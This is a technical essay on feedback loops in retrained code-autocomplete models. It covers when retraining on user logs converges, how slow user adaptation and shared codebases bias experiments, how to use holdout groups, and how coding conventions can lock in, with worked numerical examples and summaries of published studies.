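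A later study from some of the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, supports the finding with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, who again moved towards the assistant's position. Warnings before and after the task made no difference. According to Scientific American, most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. Asking users whether autocomplete has changed how they work will therefore probably give a poor estimate of its effect, and comparing groups would be better.

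These studies each tested a single task, and three used deliberately slanted suggestions, so their effects may be larger or smaller than those of an ordinary product used for months. Programmers also have less freedom than essay writers because their code has to run, but they can still choose among names, libraries and styles that work equally well. Suggestions may influence those choices as much as they influence opinions. The size of the effect on programmers has to be measured in tests on programmers.

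### Estimating ρ from successive retrainings

A team that has already retrained several times can estimate ρ without a separate experiment, by running each new version on the same prompts and recording how often its suggestion differs from the previous version's. Suppose successive versions disagree on 8%, then 5.6%, then 3.9% of the prompts. Each figure is about 0.7 times the one before, so the estimate of ρ is about 0.7. If that ratio holds, the earlier bound of ρ/(1 − ρ) times the last change limits the remaining drift to 3.9 × 0.7/0.3, or about 9 percentage points. The true drift may be lower, because the bound counts a prompt twice if its suggestion changes twice.

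This method captures everything that affects the loop in practice, including fine-tuning that stops early, but its estimates are sensitive to noise. With 10,000 prompts, sampling error means the last ratio could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8, and the remaining drift from 6 to 16 points. Randomness in training also pushes the ratio up. If two training runs on equivalent logs would disagree on 2% of the prompts anyway, the real changes are closer to 6%, 3.6% and 1.9%, which lowers the ratio to about 0.56 and the remaining drift to about 2.5 points.

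Releases also tend to come with other changes. For example, when Microsoft stopped redisplaying ignored suggestions, dismissals fell although the model was the same. If a new model had shipped that week, comparing logs from before and after would have made the drop look like an effect of the new model. *PerfGD*, an algorithm described in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026), estimates from past updates how the data change with the model and accounts for this when choosing the next update. Anything else that changed between updates would distort its estimate in the same way.

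### Changes that would have happened anyway

Programmers also change their code for reasons that have nothing to do with autocomplete, such as a new version of a library. Lee and Zrnic represent the data in round t as a mixture,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is data that the model doesn't influence and αₜ is its share. They prove that the outside share multiplies the contraction factor by 1 − αₜ. A loop with a ρ of 1.2 may never settle, but if 30% of its training data come from people the model doesn't affect, the factor falls to 0.84 and retraining contracts.

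The drawback is that the stable model changes whenever the outside data do. If the acceptance predictor has an outside share of 30% and acceptance in the outside data rises by 2 points per round, the stable prediction rises by 0.3 × 2/(1 − 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.7 points per round. Each retraining removes 86% of the gap to the current stable prediction, but the stable prediction then moves again, leaving the model about 0.8 points behind for as long as the outside data keep rising at this rate. In Lee and Zrnic's simulation with credit-scoring records, a larger outside share helped retraining when the outside data were fixed and hurt it when they changed at random every round.

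Outside changes have little effect on a test that runs two versions at the same time, because they reach both groups, but they distort the estimate from successive retrainings. The disagreement between successive versions stops shrinking once it reaches the rate of outside change, so the ratio of one disagreement to the previous one climbs towards 1 even if the loop contracts quickly. To separate outside changes from the model's own effect on users, the team can leave a small random group of users on a frozen model and train a new copy on that group's log each round. Apart from training noise, these copies differ only because of outside changes.

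### Learning the response from logged predictions

Experiments on users take weeks, so it would be convenient to learn the response from existing logs. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when this is possible. They want to know the average outcome in context x if the system were made to predict ŷ:

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

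The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets the prediction rather than just observing it. Their method is ordinary supervised learning with the logged prediction as an extra input, hence the title.

The strength of users' response, ε, provably cannot be estimated from the log of one model that always makes the same prediction in the same context. Suppose users in context x accept with probability b(x) + 0.2ŷ, where ŷ is the acceptance predictor's output, and retraining has settled, so the prediction equals the acceptance rate in every context. However large the log, it is equally consistent with the true ε of 0.2, with an ε of 1, under which users accept exactly as often as the model predicts, and with an ε of 0, under which predictions have no effect and the model is just accurate.

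Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors ran a simulation on US Census records, adding an artificial response to predictions. When they trained on predictions from a single deterministic model, the method attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. On data from a different model, it did worse than a method that ignored predictions.

Randomness in the predictions makes it possible to measure how users respond to them. In the simulation, which used 200,000 records, a little noise was enough. However, this only measures the response within the range that the noise covers, so a log in which predictions vary by 2 points is a poor guide to the effect of a 10-point change. The method can also work without randomness if the deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between context and outcome, because the predictions then vary in ways that the context's direct effect can't explain.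 A team would have to assume that this relationship is simpler than the model, since the log can't confirm it.

A third method uses fixed cutoffs. Contexts that score just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike, but the editor treats them differently, so comparing them isolates the effect of that treatment. If an editor hides suggestions that score below 25%, the log has no acceptances for them, but the team can check what users went on to write. If the suggested text ends up in the file 40% of the time just above the cutoff and 30% of the time just below it, then showing the suggestion added 10 percentage points. Without strong assumptions, this estimate holds only near the cutoff.

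Even when the method works, Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors advise using it for small, gradual updates. In their simulation, the errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the logged ones. They prove that, for a method that ignores the response altogether, the extra loss grows with the square of that distance. They also advise recording the deployed model's prediction with every observation. A display log with only the suggestion and the user's response can't support any of these estimates.

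### Users who share a codebase

The method of Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors and the two-version test both assume that each person's outcome depends only on the prediction made for that person. Programmers who work on the same files violate this assumption. A developer whose version favours one style writes that style into shared files. When a colleague with the other version opens those files, the colleague's model reads the surrounding code and starts to imitate the style. This effect, which statisticians call interference, makes the two groups more alike, so the test underestimates ε.

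Assigning individuals at random can also miss part of the response. Suppose a user's acceptance rises by 0.7 points for each one-point increase in their own version's prediction, and by another 0.35 points for each one-point increase in the average prediction of their teammates' versions. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of teammates, so the test measures a response of 0.7. When the company releases the new version to everyone, the response is 1.05. With squared error as the loss, the test would lead the company to expect retraining to settle when it would not.

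Randomizing whole teams avoids much of this bias but needs far more data. If each team supplies 500 probes and 5% of the variation in acceptance lies between teams, clustering multiplies the required sample by about 26. Detecting a one-point difference then takes about 1,700 teams per group. Ruling out a five-point gap when the true gap is one point takes about 110, which a large company could manage. Comparing the results of both kinds of test would show how much of the response passes between colleagues, though teams that share libraries or reviewers still influence one another.

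The length of the test can bias the estimate in either direction. Microsoft's Copilot experiments last 5 to 14 days, so they can capture a reaction to novelty that later fades and miss a habit that takes three months to form.

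## Setting the retraining interval when users change slowly

The convergence results for a single model assume that users react to the current model as if they had never used another. But someone who has spent a year with a noisy assistant may ignore the first good suggestions from its successor. A team that retrains before users adjust trains on a mix of their reactions to the old and new models. The retraining interval therefore affects both whether retraining converges and how much of users' response to each model the team can see.

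### Users with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr(d; θ), which takes last round's data d and the current model θ and returns this round's data. If a developer keeps the same model in place until the data stop changing, the data have reached that model's fixed-point distribution. A model and its fixed-point distribution form a stable pair if no other model has a lower average loss on that distribution. At a stable pair, neither retraining nor waiting changes the model or the data.

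Their convergence theorem uses one number, κ, to limit the influence of both the past and the model:

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ κW₁(d, d′) + κ‖θ − θ′‖.

Full retraining in every round converges to a unique stable pair if κ(1 + β/γ) is below 1. Since β is never smaller than γ, this condition can hold only if κ is below 0.5.

A retraining loop that would otherwise settle can diverge when each outcome depends partly on the previous one. If the loss is squared error and the outcome is 1 + 0.6θ, retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model by a factor of 0.6 each round. If the outcome also includes 0.6 times the previous round's outcome, the distance to the new stable model grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, because retraining sets θ to that previous outcome. The loop diverges because the effect of a prediction now accumulates. If the developer held θ fixed, the outcome would eventually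 reach 2.5 + 1.5θ, so raising θ by one unit raises the outcome by 0.6 immediately and by 1.5 in the long run.

The theorem doesn't cover users who change slowly, so their case needs a separate calculation. If users keep 90% of their old behaviour from one round to the next, κ is at least 0.9, no matter how weakly they respond to the model in the long run.

### A model of slow adaptation

Brown and colleagues also describe a geometric decay response, in which each round's data mix the previous round's data with the long-run response to the current model. Applied to the acceptance predictor, it says that users close a share δ of the gap to their long-run response between one retraining and the next:

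aₜ = (1 − δ)aₜ₋₁ + δ(b + εθₜ).

Here aₜ is the acceptance rate in round t, and b + εθ is the rate that users would eventually reach if the prediction stayed at θ. Retraining sets θₜ to aₜ₋₁, the rate in the last log. Substituting this shows that each round multiplies the distance to the stable rate by

1 − δ(1 − ε).

Suppose users gradually tire of prominently displayed suggestions, so that their long-run acceptance rate is 0.75 − 1.5θ. This example and those below are invented. The stable rate is 30%. Starting from 32%, the acceptance rate changes as follows.

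| Round | Users adapt at once (δ = 1) | Users close a tenth of the gap (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 1 | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 34.5% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 30.6% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Long run | alternates between 0% and 75% | 30.0% |

With instant adaptation the factor is −1.5, so each new model overshoots by more than the last. With δ = 0.1 the factor is 0.75, because users have moved only a tenth of the way towards their full reaction when the next model arrives, and that model corrects for the change so far.

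Slow adaptation prevents this kind of overshoot, but it can't stabilize a loop in which ε is above 1. The factor is then above 1 for every δ, so the loop still diverges, only more slowly. Slow adaptation also can't destabilize a loop that would settle if users adapted instantly. If the loss meets the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues, each round multiplies the distance between the current data and the stable data by at most 1 − δ(1 − ρ), because a share 1 − δ of the data stays where it was and the distance for the rest is multiplied by at most ρ.

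A loop is much harder to judge when users change slowly and ε is close to 1. Suppose users come to accept prominently displayed suggestions more readily, and their long-run acceptance is 0.03 + 0.9θ. The stable rate is again 30%, and the product starts at 20%. With δ = 0.1 the factor is 0.99, so the first retraining raises the prediction from 20% to 20.1%. With 100,000 logged displays, the team can measure a 20% acceptance rate only to within about 0.25 points, so it would not detect the change, even though the rate still has 9.9 points to rise. Half of that rise would take 69 more retrainings.

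Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for users with memory doesn't detect this drift either, because it only compares the deployed models with the best single model on the same data. In the example, each prediction is within 0.1 points of the acceptance rate that follows it, while any fixed prediction would be further off on average over the 69 rounds. The deployed models therefore pass the comparison easily even as acceptance climbs from 20% to 25%. A team that wants to know whether its users have stopped changing has to measure that separately.

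### Converting rounds into days

The share δ depends on how long the team waits between retrainings. In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022), the data after n steps with a fixed model are a mixture with weight λⁿ on the old behaviour and 1 − λⁿ on the full response to the new model. Here λ is the share of the gap between current behaviour and the full response that is left after one step.

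If users close 5% of the gap each day, λ is 0.95 per day. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has measured this rate for programmers.

| Retraining interval | Share of long-run response reached | Factor at ε = −1.5 | Factor at ε = 0.9 | Time to halve the distance at ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 0.99 | 0.9996 | 135 days |
| 7 days | 30% | 0.25 | 0.97 | 158 days |
| 14 days | 51% | −0.28 | 0.95 | 185 days |
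| 30 days | 79% | −0.96 | 0.92 | 254 days |
| 90 days | 99% | −1.48 | 0.90 | 598 days |

For users who tire of prominent suggestions, a retraining interval of 10 days would be almost ideal. By then they would have moved 40% of the way to their long-run response, which makes the factor almost exactly zero, so a single retraining would reach the stable rate. Any interval longer than about 31 days makes the loop diverge, so a team that waits for these users to settle before retraining, as a precaution, would cause the instability it wants to avoid.

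Cursor's cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours is in the first row. If habits matter and form at anything like this speed, its logs contain almost none of users' long-run response to the latest checkpoint. They do contain the accumulated response to the checkpoints of the past few months, which were probably similar to the latest one.

Copilot's experiments last 5 to 14 days, which puts them in the middle of the table. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, the Microsoft teams chose these durations to reflect sustained use and to reduce the influence of the day of the week. A week or two is long enough to reduce that influence, but users would have reached only 23% of their long-run response on the last day of a 5-day test. The reported metrics show a smaller share than users reach by the last day of the same test, because they total each user's activity over the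 whole test. They show about 12% of the long-run effect in 5 days, 16% in 7 days and 29% in 14 days.

Slow adaptation by users also makes the two-version test underestimate sensitivity. If the true ε is 0.9, the test gives about 0.27 on day 7 and about 0.46 on day 14. With squared error as the loss, a team that relied on either number would conclude that retraining contracts quickly, when it barely contracts.

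In principle, two readings are enough to calculate the long-run effect. Under geometric decay, the day-14 effect divided by the day-7 effect equals 1 + λ⁷, which gives λ, and the day-7 effect divided by 1 − λ⁷ is the long-run effect. Readings of 0.27 and 0.46 give a long-run effect of about 0.9, but readings of 0.30 and 0.44 give 0.56, so the calculation needs very precise data.

The calculation also assumes that users adapt at a single rate. Suppose instead that half of the effect appears within a day and the other half arrives at 1% a day. The readings on days 7 and 14 would be 53% and 57% of the long-run effect. The response would seem to have almost levelled off, and the calculation would put the long-run effect at 57% of its true size. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is,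 so they describe their guarantees as conditional statements.

### Reading acceptance by tenure

A company can look for slow changes without an experiment by plotting acceptance rate against tenure, the time since each user started using the product. A rising curve is easy to misread because it has several possible causes. Users may have learned which suggestions to trust, or they may accept more out of habit, whatever the quality. The model may have improved. The curve can also rise without any user changing, if the people who disliked the product have left.

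Drop-out alone can make users appear to accept more suggestions over time. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new users accept 35% of suggestions and the other 400 accept 15%, for an average of 27%. If half of the second group gives up within six months, the average among remaining users rises to 30%. The company can remove this effect by comparing only users who were active for the whole period, although the result then describes only people who liked the product enough to stay.

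Novelty works on a shorter timescale and can reverse the result of a test. Suppose users' curiosity about a new model raises acceptance by 4 points on the first day, and this gain fades by 20% a day. The model also slowly tires users, which eventually lowers acceptance by 5 points, with 5% of the remaining drop occurring each day. A 7-day test would show an average gain of 1.2 points and a 14-day test an average loss of 0.2 points, while the long-run loss is 5 points. During the A/B test in *All You Need Is Logs*, users began to start more completion sessions by hand. This rise could be the start of lasting trust or a few weeks of curiosity, and only a longer test could distinguish them.

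Separating learning from habituation is harder, because both are lasting changes in the same person. If users accept more of the frozen probes, the unchanging suggestions used in the two-version test, improvements in the model can't be the cause. The team can then check how many of the accepted suggestions users keep. Suppose users at first accept 25 of every 100 probes and keep 20, and six months later accept 30 and still keep 20. The number kept has not risen, which points to habituation. If they kept 25 of the 30, learning would be the better explanation. This check can fail, since users who have stopped reading suggestions carefully may also have stopped noticing the bad ones.

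Copilot's recurring engagement metric, the share of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days, covers too short a period to help set the retraining interval when users change slowly.

Averages by tenure also hide how individuals change. Ray and colleagues interpret geometric decay as either more of the population becoming aware of the new model at each step or everyone's memory of past models gradually fading. In the first case, each user's acceptance would jump once, at different times for different users, while in the second, everyone's would drift. The pooled log and the behaviour of the retraining loop are the same in both cases. But announcing the update could shorten the wait if users change when they notice the new model, while it would do little if they change as old habits fade.

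### Retraining quickly or waiting

If ε is positive and below 1, more frequent retraining reaches the end point sooner. In the table, halving the distance to it takes 135 days and about 1,600 retrainings with a 2-hour cycle, compared with 598 days and about seven retrainings with a 90-day cycle.

Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation with credit-scoring records. They divided applicants into three groups, which responded to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. The loop settled sooner with retraining every round in all settings, but it needed fewer retrainings with retraining every third round when applicants responded weakly or moderately. In those settings, accuracy also levelled off long before the models stopped changing, so a flat quality metric is poor evidence that a loop has settled.

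For loops that take small training steps, like Cursor's, the closest result comes from *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2022). It models users with memory as a Markov chain, in which each user's next state depends on the current state and the deployed model. After k steps, the expected squared distance to the stable model is at most proportional to 1/k. Under that bound, getting ten times closer takes 100 times as many steps.

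The more serious problem with quick retraining is that a diverging loop looks like a settled one. At a 2-hour interval, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by 0.9996 if ε = 0.9 and by 1.0004 if ε = 1.1. No team could tell these apart by comparing successive versions, because each version is nearly identical to the last in both cases. Yet the distance halves every 135 days when ε = 0.9 and doubles in about the same time when ε = 1.1.

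Waiting lets the team see the long-run response clearly, but it leaves users with an ageing model. Under the 5% assumption, users show 90% of their response after 45 days and 99% after 90 days. A team that only wants a stable model doesn't need to wait, because retraining also converges when users have only partly responded, but a team that wants the performatively optimal model has to know the loss each model would have once users have adjusted. The algorithms of Ray and colleagues therefore hold each model fixed for a whole period before changing it. In their simulation, built on data from a San Francisco programme that adjusted parking prices, SFpark, this approach brought occupancy closer to the target while lowering prices overall.

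Their guarantee requires the long-run sensitivity to be below γ/(2β), half the limit for plain retraining, so it wouldn't cover the example with ε = 0.9. *How to Learn When Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Zou and Ying, 2022) presents Stateful Performative Gradient Descent, an algorithm that also aims for the optimal model when users react gradually. It assumes that the data follow a distribution of a known form, which is plausible for an acceptance rate but much less so for the text of a codebase.

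### Mixing in older logs

Training on older logs as well as the latest has much the same effect as having slower users. If the newest round has weight w in the training data, the weights of earlier rounds decay geometrically, and users adapt instantly, then retraining scales distances by a factor of 1 − w(1 − ε), which is the earlier formula with w in place of δ. A team whose users react quickly and strongly could turn a divergent factor of −1.5 into 0.75 by giving the newest log a weight of 0.1.

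When users change slowly, the extra memory mostly slows convergence. With δ and w both at 0.1 and ε = 0.9, halving the distance to the stable point takes about 128 retrainings, up from 69. With ε = −1.5, each retraining multiplies that distance by about 0.9 instead of 0.75, and the acceptance rate now swings around the stable point as it converges.

Older logs also contain suggestions from earlier models, but the method that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe needs on-policy data. Reweighting the older records helps only while successive models remain similar.

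### Keeping a long-run holdout group

A holdout group is a small random set of users whom the developer keeps on an old version of the model for months while everyone else receives updates. Comparing the two groups shows the cumulative effect of many small changes, including effects that develop too slowly for short tests to detect.

Each of Copilot's published experiments drew a new random sample of users and compared a candidate with the production model of the time. The final unified model was therefore never compared directly with the original three-model system, and the Microsoft teams say their results do not establish its cumulative effect. They also decline to multiply the changes from the two phases, because the comparisons had different baselines, durations and users. In the second phase, accepted and retained characters fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.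 If every release lowered a metric by 1% and no test was large enough to detect it, six releases would lower it by almost 6%. A holdout group that stayed on the original system throughout could reveal the total change.

In the example with ε = 0.9, the holdout group keeps the 20% prediction, and its acceptance levels off at 21%. Everyone else gets a model retrained every 2 hours, and their acceptance is 23.7% after 90 days. Detecting this 2.7-point gap takes about 380 users per group, if each user sees 500 suggestions and a tenth of the variation in acceptance is between users. Week-to-week changes would have been 0.35 points or less.

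The gap alone doesn't show whether users changed or the newer models write better suggestions. Showing both groups the same frozen probes at the end of the period would distinguish the two explanations. The team can also move half of the holdout group to the current model and track how quickly their acceptance catches up to estimate δ directly.

Holdout users bear most of the burden, since they spend months with a model that the developer believes is worse. The developer has to keep the old model and a compatible editor client running. Holdout users also share files with colleagues who have the new model, and this interference probably makes the measured gap too small. Some will switch products if they notice that their colleagues have a better assistant, which brings back the drop-out problem. Replacing part of the group every few months limits these problems but leaves less time to observe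 each person's habits.

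## Checking whether the loop has more than one end point

A holdout group can show how far users have moved since a retraining loop began, but not where they would have ended up if the company had launched a different first model. In some loops the first model makes no lasting difference. In others, the first model or an accident in an early round determines which convention takes over, such as a naming style, a library or a stock phrase for ending an email.

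### Why a strong response allows several stable models

The share of code that uses convention A after one more round of retraining can be plotted against the current share. Retraining leaves the share unchanged wherever this curve meets the diagonal. If users respond weakly, the curve is flatter than the diagonal everywhere and meets it only once, which is why a loop with ρ below 1 has a single stable model. If they respond strongly, part of the curve can be steeper than the diagonal, and the curve may cross it at a low, a middle and a high share. All three crossings are performatively stable, but any small disturbance pushes the loop away from the middle one, so in practice the loop ends near the low or the high one.

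Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, give an example close to the acceptance predictor. The loss is squared error, and the probability of the outcome rises with the prediction along an S-shaped curve. Predicting 0 makes the outcome impossible and predicting 1 makes it certain, so both predictions are stable. Both have a performative risk of zero, so the loss does not favor either. With the curve they use, retraining ends at 1 if the first prediction is above about 0.23, and at 0 if it is below. An end point's region of attraction is the set of starting models that lead to it.

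Most later arguments about lock-in draw on W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose between competing technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. For example, a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* points out. Chance events give one technology an early lead, the lead attracts more adopters, and the market can become locked in. Arthur showed that the winner isn't necessarily the efficient choice, that it can't be predicted from supply and demand alone, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily dislodge it.

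A coding convention can gain from adoption in two ways. Code that looks like the rest of the project is easier to read, which is a real benefit even without a model. Retraining also makes the model suggest common conventions more often, which can lock in a convention that nobody finds more useful than the alternative.

### Two conventions

This example and the ones below are invented. Suppose that without an assistant, writers use convention A half the time and B the other half. With an assistant, they follow its suggestion with probability k and their habit otherwise. If the model suggests A with probability s, the share of A in the next log is 0.5(1 − k) + ks.

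If the model suggests A in proportion to A's share x of the data (s = x), as in the earlier example of coding styles, each round multiplies the distance from 50% by k, and the only end point is 50%.

Now let the model favour the majority, with

s = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

A 60% share in the data becomes 69% of the suggestions, while a 50% share stays at 50%. Each round multiplies a small deviation from 50% by 2k. When k is below 0.5, deviations shrink and the loop still ends at 50%. When k is above 0.5, they grow until the share reaches 50% plus or minus 50√(2k − 1) percentage points. At k = 0.8, the end points are 88.7% and 11.3%.

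| Round (k = 0.8) | Proportional, starting at 90% | Favouring the majority, starting at 51% | Favouring the majority, starting at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 75.6% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 66.4% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| 6 | 60.5% | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| 8 | 56.7% | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 54.3% | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Long run | 50.0% | 88.7% | 11.3% |

A two-point difference at the start grows to 77 points. Chance alone can produce the initial two-point difference. If the first log contains 1,000 uses of the two conventions, the standard error of the share is 1.6 points, so even a perfectly balanced start will end on one side or the other.

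A team would see little warning in the early rounds, because the share takes eight rounds to climb from 51% to 80%. At GitHub's 2025 pace of three major updates a year, that is nearly three years. The late rounds are also misleading. Close to 88.7%, each retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance, so a team that estimated ρ from successive versions would get about 0.25 and conclude that the loop contracts quickly. That estimate is correct near 88.7%, but the team couldn't tell from it that the loop has another end point.

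The less popular convention can also become dominant. If writers left to themselves would choose A only 40% of the time, the loop at k = 0.8 still has two end points, at 86% and 9%. Any starting share above about 53% leads to the higher one.

### Why picking the likeliest completion is risky

The squared formula in the example corresponds to a real setting, a sampling temperature of 0.5. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 1 samples completions in proportion to their original probabilities. Near 50%, each round multiplies a deviation by k/T, so the 50% point becomes unstable once k exceeds T.

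At a temperature near 0, the model always picks the most likely completion. The loop then has two end points for any k above zero, (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2, and reaches one of them in a single round. At k = 0.1 they are 55% and 45%, a difference that may not matter much, but at k = 0.8 they are 90% and 10%. Autocomplete developers still have a good reason to use low temperatures, since an editor usually shows one suggestion and the most likely one is usually the best guess.

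In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models whose output ends up in their own later training data. They illustrate the problem with photos of female health workers, two thirds nurses and one third doctors, who look the same in the photos. A classifier that always picks the most likely label tags every new photo as a nurse, so the next training set contains too many nurses. A model that samples its labels keeps the share at two thirds.

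They also prove a limit on the drift. Suppose that in each round people produce m new records and the model produces n. If a model's output never differs from the share in its training data by more than δ, its bias can never grow by more than

δ(m + n)/m.

When the model produces 80% of the new records (k = 0.8), the limit is 5δ. A model that samples accurately has a δ near zero, so its limit is also near zero. In the two-convention example, a temperature of 0.5 shifts the share by up to 15 points, which gives a limit of 75 points. The share can only move 50 points from where it started, so this limit does not constrain it.

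In their language experiment, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, over 13 rounds, with the model writing 80% of the new text. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive output. With a form of sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion. With beam search, which approximates the likeliest completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than their predicted limit. Overfitting the model stabilised beam search by making the model behave more like a sampler, and brought the count down to 0.8. But the overfitted model was far worse at predicting new text, so this wouldn't suit an autocomplete product.

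Taori and Hashimoto also ran an experiment with a model that labels the people in photos. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% of the people as women, and after 16 rounds the model labelled at least 95% as women. For activities in which most people were men, the labels became more male. The labels drifted towards the initial majority in both cases, as they would in a loop with two end points. However, Taori and Hashimoto didn't restart any loop from the opposite majority, so the experiment doesn't show that a second end point exists.

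Their limit assumes that people writing without the model write as they always did. It would be too low if the model's suggestions also change how people write without it, as the experiments with opinionated assistants indicate they might.

Sampling doesn't remove the risk of more than one end point if users prefer what they know. Suppose the model suggests convention A in proportion to its share x, and users, having seen common conventions more often, accept each one with a probability proportional to its share. Accepted suggestions of A are then proportional to x², and those of B to (1 − x)². A team that fine-tunes on accepted text gets the squared formula again, even at temperature 1.

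### Whether anyone has observed lock-in

Studies have repeatedly found that language models favour particular libraries and languages. None of the studies described here retrained a model on code that it had influenced, so they show a static preference, which a model could acquire from public code without any feedback loop.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The models imported NumPy, a numerical library, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. They used Pandas, a library for data tables, in 58% of tasks, but never used Polars, a newer alternative that was gaining popularity faster. When asked to start projects that need high performance, for which Python is a poor choice, the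 models still used Python most often in 23 of 40 cases and never used Rust.

A static preference can still contribute to lock-in if the model uses the majority option more often than its training data do. In Twist and colleagues' language benchmarks, each model used Python for 90% to 97% of tasks. They argue that an even sample of GitHub would give a more balanced mix of languages. Model developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the excess comes from the choice of data or from later training.

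They also found that the open models, which had default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7, kept returning to the same few libraries, while closed models with a default of 1.0 varied more. This fits the argument about temperature, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages and found that the models succeeded much more often in mainstream languages. Developers might therefore move to those languages and supply more training data for them. Gu and colleagues say their results are consistent with such a loop, but that separating the effect of AI from the advantages popular languages already had remains an open question.

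Evidence from real projects is more mixed. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) counted 3,988 different external libraries across 26,760 code changes submitted by AI agents, but only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency. An agent working in an existing project mostly uses the libraries already there, so a model's preferences probably matter most when a project begins. Autocomplete usually works inside existing files, which should weaken its influence on the choice of library but not necessarily on naming or style.

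*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports a similar division, in which AI coding help appears to standardise syntax, libraries and defaults while leaving people's overall approaches to a problem as varied as before. The evidence comes from a comparison at one point in time, and the paper treats it as an association. If the pattern holds, a team should look for lock-in in small conventions first, because programmers hand those choices over to the AI.

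There are also signs that the pull of familiar tools is weakening. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (2026), the developer Simon Willison describes getting excellent results with brand-new tools by telling an agent to read their help text first. This is one developer's experience, though, and an autocomplete model doesn't have time to read documentation. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* instead warns that once AI tools have shaped which technologies people use together, "reversing them becomes difficult", but it doesn't report a test of reversal.

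The closest thing to evidence from successive model versions concerns opinions rather than code. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three version changes the researchers could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed effects in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence, partly because other things also change over time. A drop in variety is lock-in only if it persists after its cause has gone.

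Qiu and colleagues also derive a threshold for lock-in. Suppose a model learns from N − 1 users with trust λ₁, and each user learns from the model with trust λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, the group is certain to settle on a false belief, because users treat the model's answers as independent evidence when the model partly learned those answers from them. With 100 users, this happens if both trust values exceed about 0.1. A programmer may make the same mistake by concluding that everyone uses a library because the model suggests it every day.

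### Restarting the loop from different models

Before running any experiment on users, a team can compare, for each convention of interest, A's share in the training log with A's share in the new model's suggestions for similar contexts. If A's share is 60% in the log and 69% in the suggestions, the model amplifies the majority's share, and the team should go on to test the whole loop.

The most direct test is to run the loop from several starting models. The team trains models that differ in how often they suggest A, assigns each to a separate group of users, and retrains each only on its own group's log. The groups should consist of whole teams that don't share code, for the same reason as in the sensitivity test. In the two-convention example with the majority-favouring model, one round of retraining gives these results.

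| Starting share of A | Next share, k = 0.4 | Next share, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| 30% | 36.2% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 63.8% | 77.6% |
| 90% | 69.5% | 89.0% |

At k = 0.4, every group moves towards 50%. At k = 0.8, the groups that started at 30% and 70% move further apart, so there must be an end point on each side of 50%. A team that tested only the extreme starts would see the gap between them shrink from 80 points to 78 and might mistake this for slow convergence to a single end point. Models that start near the middle are therefore more informative.

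As in the two-version test, the team has to give users time to respond. It also can't list every convention that might tip, but comparing all the groups' suggestions on one fixed set of prompts would show whether the models are becoming more alike overall, including in ways nobody thought to measure.

### Seeding the minority convention

Restarting is hard for a product with millions of users. An easier test is to start from the current model and add training examples of the minority convention for a few randomly chosen teams, to raise its share there. The developer then resumes ordinary retraining and checks whether the convention survives.

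In the example, the product has settled with A at 88.7% and B at 11.3%. If the seed raises B to 40%, B falls to 34.6% after one round and eventually returns to 11.3%. If the seed raises B to 55%, B keeps rising and settles at 88.7%.

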